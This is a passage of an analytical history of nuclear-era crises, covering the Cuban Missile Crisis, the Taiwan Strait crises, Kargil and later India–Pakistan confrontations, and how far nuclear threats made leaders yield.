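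National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk from 1997. B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries, and American planes flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing their guns nearby. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have ordered an emergency dive, believing he was under attack. He used the word "nuclear" only to refer to a newspaper headline, and said nothing of his own role. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, later gave a more dramatic account. In Ketov's version, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

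Ketov was not on board, and the crew members who told similar stories did not witness the exchange between Savitsky and Arkhipov. Savitsky had died before the story became public. But Arkhipov was openly angry about damage to the navy's reputation and had a reason to say less than he knew. Savitsky probably panicked for a moment. It is much less clear that a launch was close, and Radchenko quotes another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

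### How close war came

Sorensen reported in his 1965 biography of Kennedy that the president put the odds of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even. This was Kennedy's own impression, though the Harvard Gazette gives the same range as the view of historians. He was also estimating the chance of war, not specifically of nuclear war. Kennedy might have been more worried if he had known about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, but he also did not know how anxious Khrushchev was to get out of the crisis.

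Radchenko objects to any such number, because nobody can measure how near "the brink" was. The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence of how high the risk was. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the risk of war had been one in three or one in a hundred. Learning that no war occurred would raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 60%.

Historians disagree about what kept the peace. Plokhy, in Cockburn's summary, thinks the world escaped by "the narrowest of flukes". In *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, which Cockburn reviewed alongside Plokhy's book, Theodore Voorhees argues that much of the confrontation was posturing and that neither leader intended to start a nuclear war. Dobbs told Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end the two leaders were "pretty much on the same side", since both were looking for a way out.

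Some evidence suggests that both leaders would have yielded further if pressed. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October came before the incidents of the following day, so those incidents cannot explain his first move towards a settlement, although they may have hurried him. Rusk disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a fallback. If Khrushchev held out, the UN secretary-general would publicly propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy could accept. Before that disclosure, the historian Barton Bernstein had found in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the available documents did not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. The documents now available show that Kennedy had prepared another concession, but not that he had decided to make it.

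Even if both leaders would have backed down, a local commander could have started a war while each waited for the other to do so first. Voorhees's argument is a reason to think a deliberate nuclear attack was less likely, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out a war that began with a shooting incident over Cuba.

### Brinkmanship and its rivals as explanations

The crisis shows that Schelling was right that events could slip out of the leaders' control, and both men knew it and said so. It is less clear that this risk made Khrushchev yield. A risk can frighten an opponent only if he knows about it. The downed U-2 and the lost one could have put pressure on both leaders, because they learned of them in time. The B-59 incident could have started a war, but neither leader knew about it, so it could not have made either of them back down.

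Other explanations fit the outcome just as well. The United States had far more nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces near Cuba, and it offered concessions. Radchenko adds that Khrushchev had lived through war and lost a son in it, and that Kennedy had fought in the Second World War. Some American strategists nevertheless treat the crisis as proof that nuclear superiority wins confrontations. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes this and accuses them of neglecting primary sources or reading them selectively.

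Isolating the effect of nuclear superiority would require a similar crisis in which the weaker nuclear power had the stronger local forces. Berlin comes closer to that, since the Western garrison was deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev failed to get his treaty. His failure is some evidence that nuclear superiority helps, but the Western powers only had to deter a change in Berlin, whereas Kennedy had to compel one in Cuba and succeeded only after offering something in return.

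## The Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96

In the Taiwan Strait, it was harder to tell whether a side was trying to deter a change or compel one, because Washington and Beijing disagreed about what counted as a change.

When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists retreated to Taiwan but also kept some small islands just off the mainland. The best known, Jinmen, which Americans then called Quemoy, is less than two miles from the mainland and about 140 miles from Taiwan. American leaders were at first willing to let the Communists take Taiwan. But after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Strait, which made an invasion of Taiwan impossible.

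### The crisis of 1954–55

In 1954 the United States and the Nationalists were discussing a defence treaty. Chinese leaders feared the treaty would make Taiwan's separation permanent, after similar divisions in Germany, Korea and Vietnam. *China versus the United States*, a history that draws on translated Chinese documents, quotes Mao Zedong telling the Politburo in July that "our objective is to put pressure on the United States" not to sign. On 3 September Chinese artillery fired the first of seventy barrages at Jinmen.

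The United States signed the treaty anyway in December. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Penghu islands but left the status of the other islands unclear, and China tried to find out how far the American commitment extended. Su Yu, the chief of the general staff, ordered an attack on Yijiangshan, one of the islands around the Dachens, some 200 miles north of Taiwan. He wanted the attack to keep the coastal islands outside the treaty's scope. Mao delayed the assault when American warships began manoeuvres nearby, but on 18 January 1955 Chinese forces took the island, killing 567 Nationalist soldiers and capturing 519.

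President Dwight Eisenhower decided that the Dachens were not worth a war, and American ships evacuated the Nationalist troops there. He also asked Congress for the Formosa Resolution, which passed in late January and authorized him to use force to protect Taiwan, Penghu and "related positions". The resolution did not say whether these included Jinmen and Mazu, another island group close to the mainland, so Eisenhower could wait to decide whether to defend them while China remained unsure what he would do.

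The American and Chinese militaries were probably closest to a clash during the evacuation in February. Chinese commanders asked for permission to strike, and their superiors refused because American ships were there. Mao instructed his forces to "let the enemy evacuate safely". Chinese pilots had orders to leave American aircraft alone, even in Chinese airspace, unless the Americans attacked them.

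In March, Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke publicly about using nuclear weapons if war broke out. Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one would use a bullet. On 23 April, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told Asian and African leaders in Bandung, Indonesia, that China was willing to negotiate with the United States, and the crisis faded.

In the 1954–55 crisis, China failed to stop the defense treaty between the United States and the Nationalists, who still held Jinmen and Mazu. But China took the Dachens and several other islands, and learned that the United States would not fight for all the offshore islands.

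### Did nuclear threats make China yield in 1955?

Dulles thought the threats had helped. In his interview about going to the brink, he named Taiwan as one of three places where the United States had done so and kept the peace. The timing fits his view, since Zhou made his offer about a month after the most explicit threats.

But China had been cautious from the start. In June 1954 Mao said that Chinese forces would never be the first to fire on American troops, and in July the party's Central Committee decided to confine the conflict with the United States to diplomacy. By the end of February 1955, before Eisenhower's remark about bullets, China had taken the Dachens and tested the limits of the treaty. It could gain little more from the crisis without fighting the United States.

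China also conceded very little. Zhou offered to talk, but as Sechser and Fuhrmann point out, China neither gave up its claim to Taiwan nor accepted the American presence there. Zhou treated the quarrel with Chiang as an internal matter and the quarrel with Washington as an international one, so he could negotiate with Washington without renouncing force against Chiang.

American nuclear weapons may still have restrained China without any explicit threat. The historian Shu Guang Zhang believes that China would have tried to take Jinmen and Mazu if its leaders had not worried about American nuclear weapons. That could be true even if the threats of March 1955 added nothing, because Chinese leaders had been planning around the American bomb since the Korean War. But China also had no navy that could face the Seventh Fleet, which is enough to explain its caution at sea. *China versus the United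 States* calls the timing of Zhou's offer suggestive but "hardly definitive". A Chinese document from that spring linking the offer to the threats would be much better evidence.

### The crisis of 1958

On 23 August 1958 China resumed shelling Jinmen and also fired on Mazu. The attacks killed or wounded nearly 2,500 Nationalist personnel in two months. Talks between China and the United States had stalled the previous December, the United States had deployed nuclear weapons to Taiwan, and the Nationalists were speaking more often of retaking the mainland.

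On the day the shelling began, Mao told senior colleagues that he wanted American forces to leave Taiwan and Chiang's troops to leave Jinmen and Mazu. He and Zhou told the Soviet foreign minister that they meant to discourage Washington from a "two Chinas" policy. On 5 September, Mao said that tension could also mobilize people at home for the Great Leap Forward, his programme of rapid economic development, though by then he may have been justifying a decision he had made for other reasons. The timing doesn't fit well with some scholars' view that he wanted to challenge the United States during its intervention in Lebanon, because China began preparing before Lebanon became an issue and started shelling after that crisis was over.

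Mao was nervous, and had postponed the attack once after a sleepless night. Two days into the bombardment, he said that the 95,000 Nationalist troops on the islands were easy to handle and that the real problem was predicting what the Americans would do, since the treaty did not say whether it covered Jinmen and Mazu. The Hudson Institute argues that the crisis would never have happened if the treaty had covered the islands. Mao's remark suggests that the ambiguity made a probe more attractive. But a clearer treaty would not have removed his larger complaint about two Chinas, and he might have found another way to express it.

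The shelling amounted to a blockade of Jinmen. American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships but stopped three miles from the shore, so the Nationalists had to make the last and most dangerous part of the trip alone. Mao ordered his gunners to fire only at Nationalist ships and not to return American fire without an order. His commander on the coast, Ye Fei, asked three times whether he meant this, and Mao insisted. The limits that Washington and Beijing set on their forces made an accidental battle less likely. A stray shell could still have killed Americans, as Chinese leaders recognized before the shelling began.

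Washington and Moscow also worried about what their own allies might do. Chiang saw the islands as a base for a future attack on the mainland, according to *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis Revisited*, while Washington did not want him to draw the United States into a war over them. Mao had not told Soviet leaders about his decisions on the shelling, and they feared that he might start a nuclear war.

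### The nuclear plans of 1958

Halperin (1966) wrote *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* as a secret history for the Pentagon, using classified files and interviews with most of the leading American decision-makers. The government later released it with the passages on nuclear weapons removed. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, had copied the full text in 1971. He posted it on his website in 2017, but few people noticed until he gave it to the *New York Times* in 2021.

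The missing pages show that American military leaders pressed for a nuclear first strike on China, accepting that the Soviet Union might retaliate and millions might die, according to The Japan Times (2021). Morton Halperin told the National Security Archive (2021) that officials then called nuclear weapons "conventional" and ordinary bombs "obsolete iron bombs". The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Eisenhower that their forces in the area could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. He authorized them to resist an invasion of Jinmen but kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself.

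Halperin concluded in 1966 that the United States "came fairly close to using tactical nuclear weapons". In 2021 he went further and said that only China's decision not to invade had prevented a nuclear war. He knew much more about American plans than about Chinese intentions, which he had to infer from newspapers, radio broadcasts and American intelligence. Chinese sources now available suggest that Mao hoped to make the Nationalists leave Jinmen without landing troops there, and that he held back once the Americans became involved. An invasion was therefore probably less likely than Washington feared. If one had begun, Eisenhower would have had very little time to find an alternative to nuclear weapons.

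The evidence of nuclear deterrence is better for 1958 than for 1955. Wu Lengxi, the editor of the *People's Daily*, recalled Mao saying in late October that China had only "hand grenades", which were good enough for fighting Chiang's troops on the islands but not for fighting Americans with nuclear weapons.

### Shelling on alternate days

Negotiations began on 15 September. China rejected a ceasefire, which it thought would strengthen the Nationalists and make Taiwan's separation more likely. On 30 September Dulles hinted that the Nationalist troops might leave Jinmen and Mazu, which would have met one of the demands Mao had made in August.

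Mao decided he did not want the islands on those terms. Zhou said Dulles was offering to exchange the islands for Taiwan and Penghu. If the Nationalists gave up their last positions beside the mainland, Taiwan would look more like a separate country. Mao now described the islands as a noose around the Americans that China could loosen, or tighten whenever it needed tension. On 25 October China announced that it would shell Jinmen only on odd-numbered days.

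The Nationalists could now land supplies on even-numbered days, and China could continue the civil war without trying to win it. The gunners used live shells until 1961, then fired propaganda leaflets until 1979.

Several scholars think Mao used the noose argument to cover a retreat. He certainly emphasized it more after the bombardment had failed, and it helped him save face. But he turned down a chance to gain the islands peacefully, which is hard to explain if he cared only about appearances. The United States had kept Jinmen out of Communist hands without a war, and Mao could say that he had kept Taiwan tied to China. Neither side got what it had demanded, so the result was a stalemate, but one that both could accept more easily than most.

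### The crisis of 1995–96

By 1995 the United States recognized the government in Beijing and had only unofficial relations with Taiwan. In May, President Bill Clinton gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, Lee's alma mater. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had assured China that Lee would not get one, but Congress had backed the visit almost unanimously. Gunness and Saunders (2022), in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, describe the visit as the catalyst for the crisis rather than its cause. China already believed that Taiwan was moving towards independence with American help. It wanted to reverse American policy, stop Lee from seeking a larger international role and weaken his support at home.

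In July China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea about 80 miles from Taiwan. Its generals had offered more aggressive options but had told the leadership that China could not successfully invade. The United States responded mildly. Christopher gave China a letter reaffirming existing policy and said that future visits would be "personal, unofficial, and rare". Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in October.

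China held landing exercises before Taiwan's legislative election in December. The ruling party nearly lost its majority and the US government again said little, so Chinese leaders seem to have concluded that military pressure worked. They planned larger exercises for the presidential election of 23 March 1996, Taiwan's first by popular vote.

On 8 March three missiles landed in zones less than 50 miles from Taiwan's two main ports. Defense Secretary William Perry warned a visiting Chinese official of "grave consequences" if China attacked, and the official replied that China had no intention of attacking. Clinton then ordered two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The *Independence* went to waters east of Taiwan, with more than a hundred journalists on board. The *Nimitz* sailed slowly from the Persian Gulf and stayed near the Philippines. Neither entered the Strait, because American leaders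 thought that would be too provocative.

American and Taiwanese intelligence agreed that China was putting on a show of force. Taiwan had two well-placed agents in the Chinese military who described the plans. But the Taiwanese worried much more than the Americans about their smaller islands, and at one point believed China planned to occupy one of them, Dongju. They had also obtained Chinese reports that proposed seizing islands if Taiwan retaliated. A missile that hit a ship or a town could have led Taiwan to retaliate and China to seize islands, even though nobody was planning an invasion.

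American leaders wanted the carriers to deter further coercion and reassure allies. The carriers may have reassured allies, but they did not stop the exercises. China fired a fourth missile on 13 March, three days after Washington announced the second carrier group, and went ahead with landing drills, though bad weather reduced them. The carriers also did little to prevent an invasion, since China had not planned one and could not have carried one out.

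Lee won 54% of the vote, and many observers thought Chinese attacks on him had helped him. China had wanted a ban on visits like his but obtained a promise that they would be rare. The American show of strength contributed to China's later military build-up, according to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*.

### Deterrence in Washington, compellence in Beijing

American leaders saw their threats over Taiwan as deterrent, because China could comply by doing nothing. Chinese leaders saw the same threats as a demand to abandon a civil war that the Communists had nearly won. If the status quo is taken to be that of early June 1950, when Washington was prepared to let Taiwan fall, then the United States changed it by sending in the Seventh Fleet.

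Chinese leaders also thought that doing nothing meant losing ground. They saw the treaty of 1954, the stalled talks of 1957 and the visa of 1995 as steps towards Taiwan's permanent separation, so they probably didn't think they were being asked to preserve the status quo. Mao's argument was more than propaganda, because he made it in closed meetings as well as in public.

Beijing regarded its use of force as a defence against these steps, while Washington saw it as an attempt to change the status quo. The disagreement was explicit in August 1995, when China asked for a new joint communiqué on Taiwan because it wanted the United States to return to its earlier policy. Christopher refused on the grounds that American policy had not changed.

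In *Understanding the Historical Record*, Swaine counts a crisis strategy as deterrent if it aims to prevent *or reverse* an opponent's gains. By that definition, both the American fleet and the Chinese missiles could count as deterrents. Schelling's definition treats reversing a gain as compellence, but applying it still requires deciding when the status quo began.

In 1958 the United States wanted to deter China from invading Jinmen and to compel it to stop shelling the island. China did not invade, but it continued the shelling for years. This fits Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence, unless Mao never intended to invade. The outcome also suggests that American officials should have expected more resistance than a purely deterrent threat would produce, because Chinese leaders saw compliance as a loss.

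### Chinese exercises since 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with live-fire exercises in zones around the island and fired ballistic missiles, some over the island itself. China has since held more large exercises, usually after an event it objected to.

| Date | Exercise | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Live-fire drills around Taiwan | Pelosi's visit |
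| April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with Pelosi's successor in California |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | President Lai Ching-te's inauguration |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | A speech in which Lai called China a hostile foreign force |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | A large American arms sale to Taiwan |

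China neither named nor announced its most recent large deployment. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) reports a Taiwanese security official as saying that China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels across the region in early November 2026, a larger deployment than Justice Mission 2025. The official compared China to a robber who points a hidden gun at a bank teller to get the money without setting off the alarm. China described its aircraft carrier's part in the activity as routine.

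Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concludes that the activity in October and November was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. Much of it took place far from Taiwan. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, reports that Taiwan detected fewer than eight Chinese navy ships a day around the island on average in November. It counted 294 military flights, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. It detected no flights on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. One quiet day is weak evidence, but it contrasts sharply with March 1996.

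In the 1950s China killed Nationalist soldiers and seized islands. In its recent exercises it has done neither, but it has surrounded Taiwan with forces it did not have in 1958 or 1996. China already had nuclear weapons in 1996, but it can now also threaten American ships that come to Taiwan's aid, so sending two carriers would be a riskier signal today than it was then.

The earlier confrontations also had recognizable endings, although the 1958 crisis ended with shelling on a schedule rather than a complete halt. Patrols now continue after the exercises end. Analysts quoted in CNA's *'Extraordinary confluence'* (2026) say China is trying to make a wider range of operations routine, including coast guard activity east of Taiwan. This resembles Schelling's salami tactics more than a game of chicken, since no single patrol is worth a war and China rarely sets a deadline for anyone to yield.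 Routine operations could also make a real attack harder to recognize. Gunness and Saunders expect any future warning to be late and ambiguous, because China's forces are now strong enough that an exercise could be preparation for war.

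## Kargil in 1999 and later crises between India and Pakistan

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan tried to present India with a fait accompli, and India fought rather than accept it.

India and Pakistan had already gone to war in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. Both claim Kashmir, a mountainous region divided between them by a ceasefire boundary called the Line of Control. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, visited his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore, and they agreed to pursue peace through direct talks. By then the Pakistani army was well into preparing to cross the line.

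### What the planners expected

Over the winter, soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry occupied peaks on the Indian side near the town of Kargil, at 14,000 to 16,000 feet. From there they could threaten the highway India uses to supply Ladakh, where Indian troops also face China. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants. According to CLAWS, an Indian military think tank, some militants did take part, mainly to support that story.

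Pakistan's planners knew India would find the intruders in the spring. They expected to hold off Indian counterattacks until snow closed the passes again, which would give their men time to fortify the positions. They did not think India would widen the war to other parts of the border. They hoped other governments would see the operation as normal for Kashmir, where India had seized the Siachen Glacier in 1984 and kept it. If foreign pressure then produced a ceasefire, Pakistan would still hold the heights.

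Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) that Pakistan expected nuclear weapons to keep the fighting small. He says Pakistan treated its arsenal as a form of immunity while it tried to change the boundary, and wanted fear of nuclear war to make outside powers restrain India. Pakistani accounts differ. Some Pakistanis later said that the operation had pre-empted an Indian attack, though Shahid Aziz, a retired Pakistani general, rejected this.

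### What India did

The intruders ambushed Indian patrols in late April, and India took several weeks to work out who they were. By the end of May, Indian officers believed the intruders held as many as 70 positions. India eventually sent about 30,000 troops against perhaps 5,000. It also used its air force in combat for the first time since 1971, and lost two jets and a helicopter in the first few days of air strikes.

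India told its pilots not to cross the Line of Control and announced the restriction publicly, so that Pakistan would not mistake the air campaign for the start of a wider war. The restriction made the fighting harder, because Indian soldiers had to attack uphill against prepared positions while India could not strike the bases behind them.

India did not widen the war, as the planners had expected, but their men could not hold the heights as planned. The planners also misjudged how other countries would react. China advised a return to the earlier positions, the G8 group of leading economies called on Pakistan to respect the line, and the US Congress began considering a resolution to suspend international loans to Pakistan.

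On 12 June the Pakistani foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, went to Delhi and proposed a ceasefire and a joint review of where the line ran. Accepting would have left the intruders in place and put the boundary in question. India replied that Pakistan had to undo the aggression before any negotiations. Indian intelligence had recorded phone calls in which General Pervez Musharraf, the head of the Pakistani army, discussed the operation with his chief of staff. India suspected that Sharif did not know the whole plan and sent him the transcripts. It also showed them to other governments.

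### The meeting at Blair House

By July Pakistan was losing ground. On 3 July Sharif phoned President Bill Clinton and asked to come to Washington at once. ThePrint reports that Clinton set two conditions: Sharif had to agree to withdraw, and the United States would not intervene in the Kashmir dispute in a way that seemed to reward the incursion. Sharif accepted neither but said he was on his way.

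They met the next day at Blair House, the president's guest house, for about three hours. Clinton compared the danger to the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Outlook India's *Excerpts*, he also had a press statement ready that put all the blame on Pakistan. During a break he phoned Vajpayee to tell him how the talks were going.

The White House aide Bruce Riedel later wrote, in a book quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that Sharif wanted to withdraw "with some cover". Clinton's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999) gave him a little cover. In it, the two leaders agreed that "concrete steps will be taken" to restore the Line of Control, without mentioning Pakistani troops or a withdrawal. Clinton promised to take "a personal interest" in getting India and Pakistan talking again once the line was restored.

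American officials were blunter at the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Official on President's Meeting* (1999). They said they understood that the forces would now withdraw, but would not tell reporters whether Sharif had admitted that the troops were his. They also said that Pakistan would restore the Line of Control first, then the fighting would stop, and then talks would resume. Pakistan had wanted the ceasefire to come first, because that would have preserved the fait accompli.

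On 11 July Aziz still said the militants had given a "positive response" to a Pakistani appeal. A month later Pakistan gave gallantry awards to nearly a hundred of its soldiers, most of whom had died, which made it hard to maintain that the fighters were militants. Sharif's quarrel with the army worsened, and Musharraf overthrew him in October.

### Did Pakistan prepare its nuclear weapons?

In *Farewell, Sandy Berger, the Clinton Man Who Stopped Armageddon*, Riedel (2015) recalls the national security adviser telling Clinton before the meeting that the president had "one shot at stopping the spiral". According to The Independent, Riedel also wrote that the CIA had warned in its secret daily brief that morning that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use. In an earlier paper, which Dawn described in 2002, he said that the army had made these preparations without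 Sharif's knowledge.

Musharraf denied that Pakistan had moved any nuclear weapons, and India denied moving its own. Sood thinks American satellites may have detected activity at a missile range and an air base, which would not show what Pakistan intended. Many news stories repeat the claim, but most rely on Riedel's account. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, also remembered "vast and unprecedented peril", though he was reacting to the same intelligence. The two men's memories are good evidence that the White House was alarmed, but much weaker evidence of what the Pakistani army was doing.

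Pakistan made one public threat. On 30 May its foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said the country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Two days later a spokesman said Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons. India called the remark irresponsible and continued its campaign.

### Why Kargil was neither a swerve nor a crash

The fighting ended on 26 July. India counted 527 dead, and Pakistan's army later listed 453 of its own. Other figures for Pakistani deaths range from Musharraf's 357 to the 4,000 given by Sharif, who had good reason to make the army's operation look like a disaster. An American estimate is about 700.

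Political scientists usually require 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war. India's and Pakistan's official counts for Kargil add up to 980, but most other estimates put it over the threshold, and scholars generally treat it as a war.

Pakistan yielded only after more than two months of fighting, when it was already losing. If the crash in the payoff table means any war, the two countries crashed, but if it means nuclear war, which both governments feared most, they avoided it and Pakistan swerved late. Sharif's withdrawal is poor evidence that nuclear danger makes leaders yield, since military defeat and diplomatic isolation would also explain it.

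### The mobilization of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen from Pakistan-based groups attacked the Indian parliament. India demanded that Pakistan hand over the groups' leaders, gave it a list of twenty names, and mobilized its army. Pakistan mobilized in response, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other along the border.

Musharraf, by then president, banned five militant organizations on 12 January 2002, and his police detained more than 800 people. Tension rose again on 14 May, when militants killed 34 soldiers and family members at an Indian army camp. Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles later that month. Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, visited in early June and got Musharraf to pledge to end infiltration across the line "permanently". Armitage announced the pledge publicly at India's request. By late June infiltration and firing across the line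 had fallen by 90%, according to Sood.

India never crossed the border. Its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said that officials had expected Pakistan to threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed, but thought their actual use "uncertain, perhaps doubtful". He was more certain that crossing would lead to all-out war. India's army had also taken more than a month to get ready, while Pakistan's had been faster because it had less distance to cover. By the time India could attack, a quick raid was no longer possible.

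Indian officials believed the mobilization had brought some results, but it cost about $1.5 billion and led to 798 casualties without a battle. Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear programme, said India's coercion had failed because nuclear weapons had cancelled its advantage in conventional forces. Sechser and Fuhrmann also count India's threat as a failure.

### The air raids of 2019

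On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian jets dropped bombs at Balakot, outside the disputed territory. India said they had hit one of the group's training camps, which it described as "a non-military terrorist target", and that the operation was over. Pakistan said the bombs had landed on an empty hillside.

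The next morning Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control. In the air battle, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing six. Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo later wrote that Indian officials had told him Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while the Pakistani army chief told another American official that India had moved first. Pompeo said it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but considers American diplomacy crucial.

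Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, calling it a "peace gesture". The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, who was campaigning for re-election, said India's pressure had forced Pakistan to release him. Both governments could tell voters they had hit the other side and then prevailed. India's demand for the pilot's return was also easy to meet, because it required no concession on Kashmir or militant groups.

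### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and asked for an international investigation. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. In an official statement it called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory" and said it had hit no military targets.

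In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs what happened next from official briefings, debris and satellite images. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, and the crisis could have ended there with a success for each side. Instead, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India on the next two nights, though it publicly denied doing so. India hit air defence sites and said it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Because of the denial, many Pakistanis saw the strikes as a new attack rather than a response.

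On the night of 9–10 May Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India hit at least eleven sites, including an air base close to the Pakistani army's headquarters and about a kilometre from Pakistan's nuclear planning offices. Neither side sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and ground troops exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. Fewer than 200 people died in the four days.

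Vice President JD Vance said on 8 May that the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving alarming intelligence whose content is still unknown, he phoned Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to the Pakistani army chief. On the morning of 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the nuclear command body, but about three hours later the defence minister said none was planned. That afternoon the two armies' directors of military operations agreed over their hotline to a ceasefire.

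The governments still disagree about much of this:

| Question | India's position | Pakistan's position | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who died in the strikes of 7 May? | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Clary doubts that many militants were there, because Pakistan had warning |
| How many Indian aircraft did Pakistan shoot down on 7 May? | Gave no number at the time | Six | Some evidence for up to four |
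| How badly did the final strikes damage air bases? | Limited damage at four Indian sites | Major damage at Indian bases | Satellite images show clear damage in Pakistan and little in India |
| Who arranged the ceasefire? | The two armies, without mediation | Thanked President Trump | Both the hotline and American diplomacy mattered |

BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from both countries, describes a ceasefire agreed over a hotline after diplomacy by the United States and others. India has a reason to play down the American role because it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, while Pakistan has a reason to emphasize it because it has long sought such mediation.

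A year later, the ceasefire was largely holding and both governments still claimed success, according to *Operation Sindoor And The Illusion Of Control In Nuclear South Asia* (2026), an opinion article whose title uses India's name for its strikes.

### Do nuclear weapons make small wars safer to start?

If both sides are confident that nuclear weapons will prevent a full-scale war, either may feel safer starting a small one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Nautilus Institute's *The India-Pakistan Conflict* applies it to Kargil, suggesting that historians may come to see the conflict as the first war that nuclear weapons caused. The timing is consistent with this, since Musharraf became army chief and received the plan a few months after the 1998 tests. But India had seized Siachen without a tested arsenal, and Pakistan had sent forces into Kashmir before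 either country had one, so states can take this kind of gamble without nuclear protection.

Others emphasize restraint. India kept its aircraft on its own side in 1999, held its army back in 2002, and took no military action after gunmen from Pakistan killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008. Since Kargil, neither country has tried to seize territory from the other on a similar scale. Sood's conversations with officials show how hard it is to attribute this restraint to nuclear weapons. Some officials thought Pakistan's arsenal had deterred India in 2008, while others thought India lacked the means to hit the militants' leaders without killing bystanders.

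India's restraint has weakened since then, although Pakistan's arsenal has not:

| Attack that began the crisis | India's military response | Pakistan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2001 | Mobilized but did not cross the border | Mobilized |
| Mumbai, 2008 | None | Detained some militant leaders |
| Uri army camp, 2016 | Raids just across the Line of Control | Denied that they had happened |
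| Pulwama, 2019 | One air strike beyond Kashmir | Air raid the next day |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | Missile and drone strikes, eventually on air bases | Drones and ballistic missiles |

Russell Leng found a similar hardening in his study of the rivals' earlier crises. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary describes the recent change as welcome, arguing that air power is now a normal option and gives India more room to use force below the nuclear level. The Stimson Center study predicts that future crises will become more severe. These judgements are compatible, since India may have correctly found that it can use more force than it once thought, but still not know the limit.

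The two views of nuclear weapons are also compatible. Suppose that without them a rivalry would produce five clashes in a generation, each with a 20% chance of becoming a full-scale war. The expected number of full-scale wars would be one. If nuclear weapons triple the number of clashes but cut the chance of escalation to 5%, the expected number falls to 0.75, but any such war could be nuclear. Whether this is an improvement depends mostly on how likely a full-scale war would be to turn nuclear, which can't be estimated from the record because no full-scale war has occurred since the 1998 tests.

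The United States also complicates the comparison with chicken, because it helped to end every one of these crises except the one in 2016. A driver who expects someone else to stop the cars has less reason to swerve, and both governments have had reason to exaggerate the danger when speaking to Washington. The 2016 crisis ended without American help because Pakistan denied that the Indian raids had happened, so it had no need to retaliate. Pakistan could not have made such a denial in 2025, when people in the capital heard explosions at an air base.

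## The India–China standoffs at Doklam and Galwan

India's other nuclear-armed neighbour is China, and the two armies have faced each other across a disputed Himalayan border since they fought a war there in 1962. In 2017 they confronted each other at Doklam for ten weeks, and nobody died. In 2020 they fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 soldiers died, although neither side fired a shot.

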